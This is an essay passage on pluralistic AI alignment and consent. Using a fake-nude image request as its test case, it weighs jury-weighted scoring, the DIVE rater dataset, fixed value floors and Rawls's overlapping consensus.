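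*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies to AI the economic concept of a principal, someone who delegates a task to an agent. LaCroix treats an AI system as the agent and divides its possible principals into two overlapping groups. "Shareholders" build, deploy, profit from or use the system, and "stakeholders" are affected by it. LaCroix expects the most serious failures where the two groups are different people. On this account, an image generator can be well aligned with a man who wants a fake nude and badly misaligned with the woman in it, and it makes no sense to ask whether the generator is aligned in general.

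Ziems, Zhao et al. (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, make a similar point about patients whose doctors use AI to take notes. They admit that no formula determines which of the people affected should come first. They suggest considering who is most likely to be harmed and who had little say in the design, and both descriptions fit the colleague.

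A supporter of morality-based law could use the same argument. If Bickel and George were right about the shared moral environment, Request A also affects people who never use the generator, such as parents in Jakarta. Pluralistic designs leave out those parents as well as the colleague. So the argument about third parties doesn't by itself support a consent standard. It shows that a provider needs some view of whose complaints count, which it can't get by distributing answers more fairly among users.

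### Can extra weight protect the people affected?

One of Sorensen and colleagues' proposals does make room for third parties. A developer chooses a "jury", estimates how each juror would rate a response, and combines the ratings into one score. The jury can over-represent people who face more harassment. With *n* jurors whose ratings are *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the score can be:

*W* = [(*r*₁^(1−α) + … + *r*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

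The number α sets how much the unhappiest jurors count. At α = 0, the score is the ordinary average. As α rises, low ratings pull the score down more, and in the limit only the lowest rating matters. The formula needs a special form at α = 1.

In the following invented example, nine users and the colleague rate two possible rules for Request B.

| Rule | Each user's rating | Colleague's rating | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 2 | Lowest rating only |
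|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the fake | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Refuse | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.7 |

The ordinary average favours making the fake, although the users would barely miss it and the colleague would suffer badly. At α = 2 the jury refuses, but with 99 users instead of nine, making the fake again scores higher, by 0.83 to 0.70. Only deciding by the lowest rating protects the colleague however many users there are.

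That rule gives a veto to whoever is unhappiest. On Request A, a single juror who couldn't bear the thought of other people looking at explicit pictures could stop everyone from making them. Hart objected to this kind of power. A developer who wants to give a veto to the colleague but not to the offended juror must already believe that a person has a special say over sexual images of herself. That belief is the basis of consent-based law, so the jury can apply it but can't justify it.

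### What DIVE measured

Weighting also requires data on how different groups judge images, and the DIVE dataset is a serious attempt to collect it. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity. The raters judged 1,000 AI-generated images alongside their prompts. The researchers had selected 300 of the images for sexually explicit content and the rest for violence or bias. Raters used a five-point scale to score how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

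Women rated the images as more harmful to themselves than men did, averaging 1.08 compared with 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 4. Black raters averaged 1.20 and white raters 0.77. The groups differed less when they estimated how other people would react. In a simulation with small panels of raters, women flagged between 9 and 14 images in each category that men considered safe, which is at most about 5% of the explicit images.

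The differences between the existing safety checks were larger. The researchers compared two automatic filters with the majority verdict of reviewers trained in safety policy. All three rated 115 of the 300 explicit images safe and 51 unsafe, and disagreed on the other 134. A provider that chooses a filter is therefore choosing between different views of what is too explicit, even if it consults nobody.

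DIVE probably overstates how much people disagree about ordinary images, because the researchers favoured ones that trained reviewers had already disagreed about. It also covers a narrow range of people, since all the raters lived in the United States or Britain, spoke fluent English and had agreed to view harmful content. The researchers recruited Middle Eastern raters as part of the "East Asian" group, so the results are weak evidence of how people from the Middle East would view a removed veil. An AI model can't easily fill such gaps. When the researchers told a small model to rate images as a member of a given group would, its ratings correlated with that group's real ratings at only about 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

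The main limitation for Request B is that the raters judged how harmful a picture was to look at, and nobody asked them to imagine being the person in it. A fake nude that looks tasteful to a stranger could still seriously harm the colleague. DIVE could help a provider set a filter for Request A, which depends on how people react to the picture, but it can't replace the colleague's own answer for Request B.

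### Should some limits be fixed?

If weighting can't reliably protect the colleague, a provider could block some requests under every setting. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may rule out some behaviour and let models vary within the remaining range. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a position paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that the field treats these limits as secondary and should put them first.

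Kazeev and Phan argue that many widespread values conflict with what AI companies publicly stand for. For example, about 30% of adults worldwide believe that physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly, and 67 countries criminalise consensual gay sex. They write that a model that faithfully represented every population's views on such matters would give "bias a menu" rather than remove prejudice. Since companies will override some of these views anyway, Kazeev and Phan want them to do so openly.

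One pluralistic alignment proposal has three tiers. The first covers language, manners and other conventions, which should vary freely. The second covers advice on real trade-offs, such as between independence and duty to one's family, which should also vary freely. The third is a fixed minimum that requires a model to be competent and to pursue competence only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful.

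Request A seems to belong among the trade-offs wherever the picture is legal, because no outside test shows which side is right. Request B should fall below the floor, but the four commitments don't clearly exclude it. A labeled fake nude deceives nobody, many countries have no law against making one, and a competent generator would make it well. Kazeev and Phan keep separate safety limits for lawful but harmful output, which would presumably cover the fake, but then the protection comes from those limits rather than the floor. The commitments are also insufficient for domestic violence, one of their own examples, because accuracy requires a model to describe the injuries truthfully but not to condemn the man who caused them, which requires a further value.

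So the floor needs at least one commitment about how people may treat each other, and consent is an obvious candidate. Kazeev and Phan might resist adding it. They answer the charge that their floor is merely Western by pointing out that each part can be tested against something other than people's preferences, as accuracy can be tested against reality. Consent only partly meets that standard. Public opinion can't change whether the colleague agreed, but treating her agreement as decisive is a value judgment.

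Pluralists can reply that the surveys Kazeev and Phan rely on mostly measure general attitudes, which Yao and colleagues found to be a poor guide to people's judgements in real situations. They can also cite Agarwal and colleagues, who point out that language models already lean towards Western values, so anything a provider leaves fixed by default will probably lean that way too. This is a good reason to keep the list of limits short, but not to abandon limits altogether.

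LaCroix sees alignment as a continuing task for institutions rather than something engineers can finish, and so would ask who sets the floor and how the people affected can challenge it. Kazeev and Phan partly address this concern by proposing that developers publish each version of the floor with their reasons and accept challenges from affected communities, researchers and regulators.

### Telling settled questions from open ones

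A provider with both fixed and variable rules has to decide which requests belong under which. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can use this kind of distinction to judge answers. The test has 4,750 question-answer pairs in 14 languages. Human annotators first decided whether each issue was a matter of consensus or of legitimate disagreement. On a consensus issue, an answer failed if it wavered or made excuses for misconduct. On a disputed issue, it failed if it left out important perspectives or pushed one side.

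Ten leading models agreed with the annotators' final verdict on 69% to 76% of answers when given only a short definition, and on 74% to 83% when given a detailed checklist. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded, sometimes required balance on subjects with broad agreement. A chatbot that made the same mistake with Request B might give arguments for and against undressing a colleague.

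However, consensus is an imperfect guide to what should be fixed. Chen et al. allow a region's laws or customs to settle an issue there, but a local majority can't consent on the colleague's behalf.

### Is consent a partisan limit?

Someone who believes that all pornography is wrong may suspect that a consent rule is just liberal morality presented as safety policy. The American philosopher John Rawls addressed a more general version of this problem in *Political Liberalism* (1993), asking how people with deeply different religions and philosophies could live under shared principles of justice. His answer was an *overlapping consensus*, in which people endorse the same principles for reasons from their own beliefs. He contrasted this with a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win.

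Whether such a consensus can include consent depends on the rule. A rule can treat consent as a veto and forbid anyone to make a sexual image of a real person who hasn't agreed to it. Or it can treat consent as a licence and accept any sexual image as long as every real person in it has agreed.

Opponents of pornography can accept the veto. A Catholic can object that the picture injures an unwilling woman's dignity, and a Muslim can object that someone else has made her appear immodest. Neither has to believe that her consent would have made the picture right. But both would have to reject the licence, because it permits Requests A and D.

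Rawls's contrast with a truce supports this distinction. The veto would survive a victory by either side, because opponents of pornography would still forbid the fake in Request B if they had the power to ban all pornography, and so would liberals if they had the power to legalise everything consensual. An arrangement under which a generator refuses Request A in Jakarta and allows it in Copenhagen probably wouldn't survive, because many people on each side would extend their own rule to the other city if they could. It may be a good truce, but a provider shouldn't present it as a shared principle.

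Rawls's consensus includes only "reasonable" doctrines, whose followers already accept one another as free and equal citizens. A man who thinks he may decide for his wife whether to make a sexual image of her doesn't accept the veto. Rawls could call that view unreasonable, but then the consensus holds partly because its definition excludes someone who disagrees. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls asked less of societies that aren't liberal. He expected them to respect a short list of human rights, which included freedom from slavery but not control over one's own image. He was also writing about states and their basic institutions, not the rules for a company's product.

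The veto therefore favors the person shown over anyone who claims the right to decide for her. But a provider can defend it to opponents of pornography without asking them to give up any of their beliefs, because it requires nobody to make, watch or approve of a sexual picture. The burden falls on users who want sexual images of people who haven't agreed, and they lose only a company's help in making them.

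The agreement is weaker on Request C, because people differ about which images are sexual or intimate enough for the veto to apply. Steerable pluralism could help if operators' settings could only add protection for real people. A service in Malaysia could then forbid its users to edit out a veil, but no service could permit Request B. Users of services without the Malaysian rule could still have the veil edited out of the woman's photograph. The provider could prevent this by making the refusal to uncover a real woman's hair part of the fixed limit everywhere.
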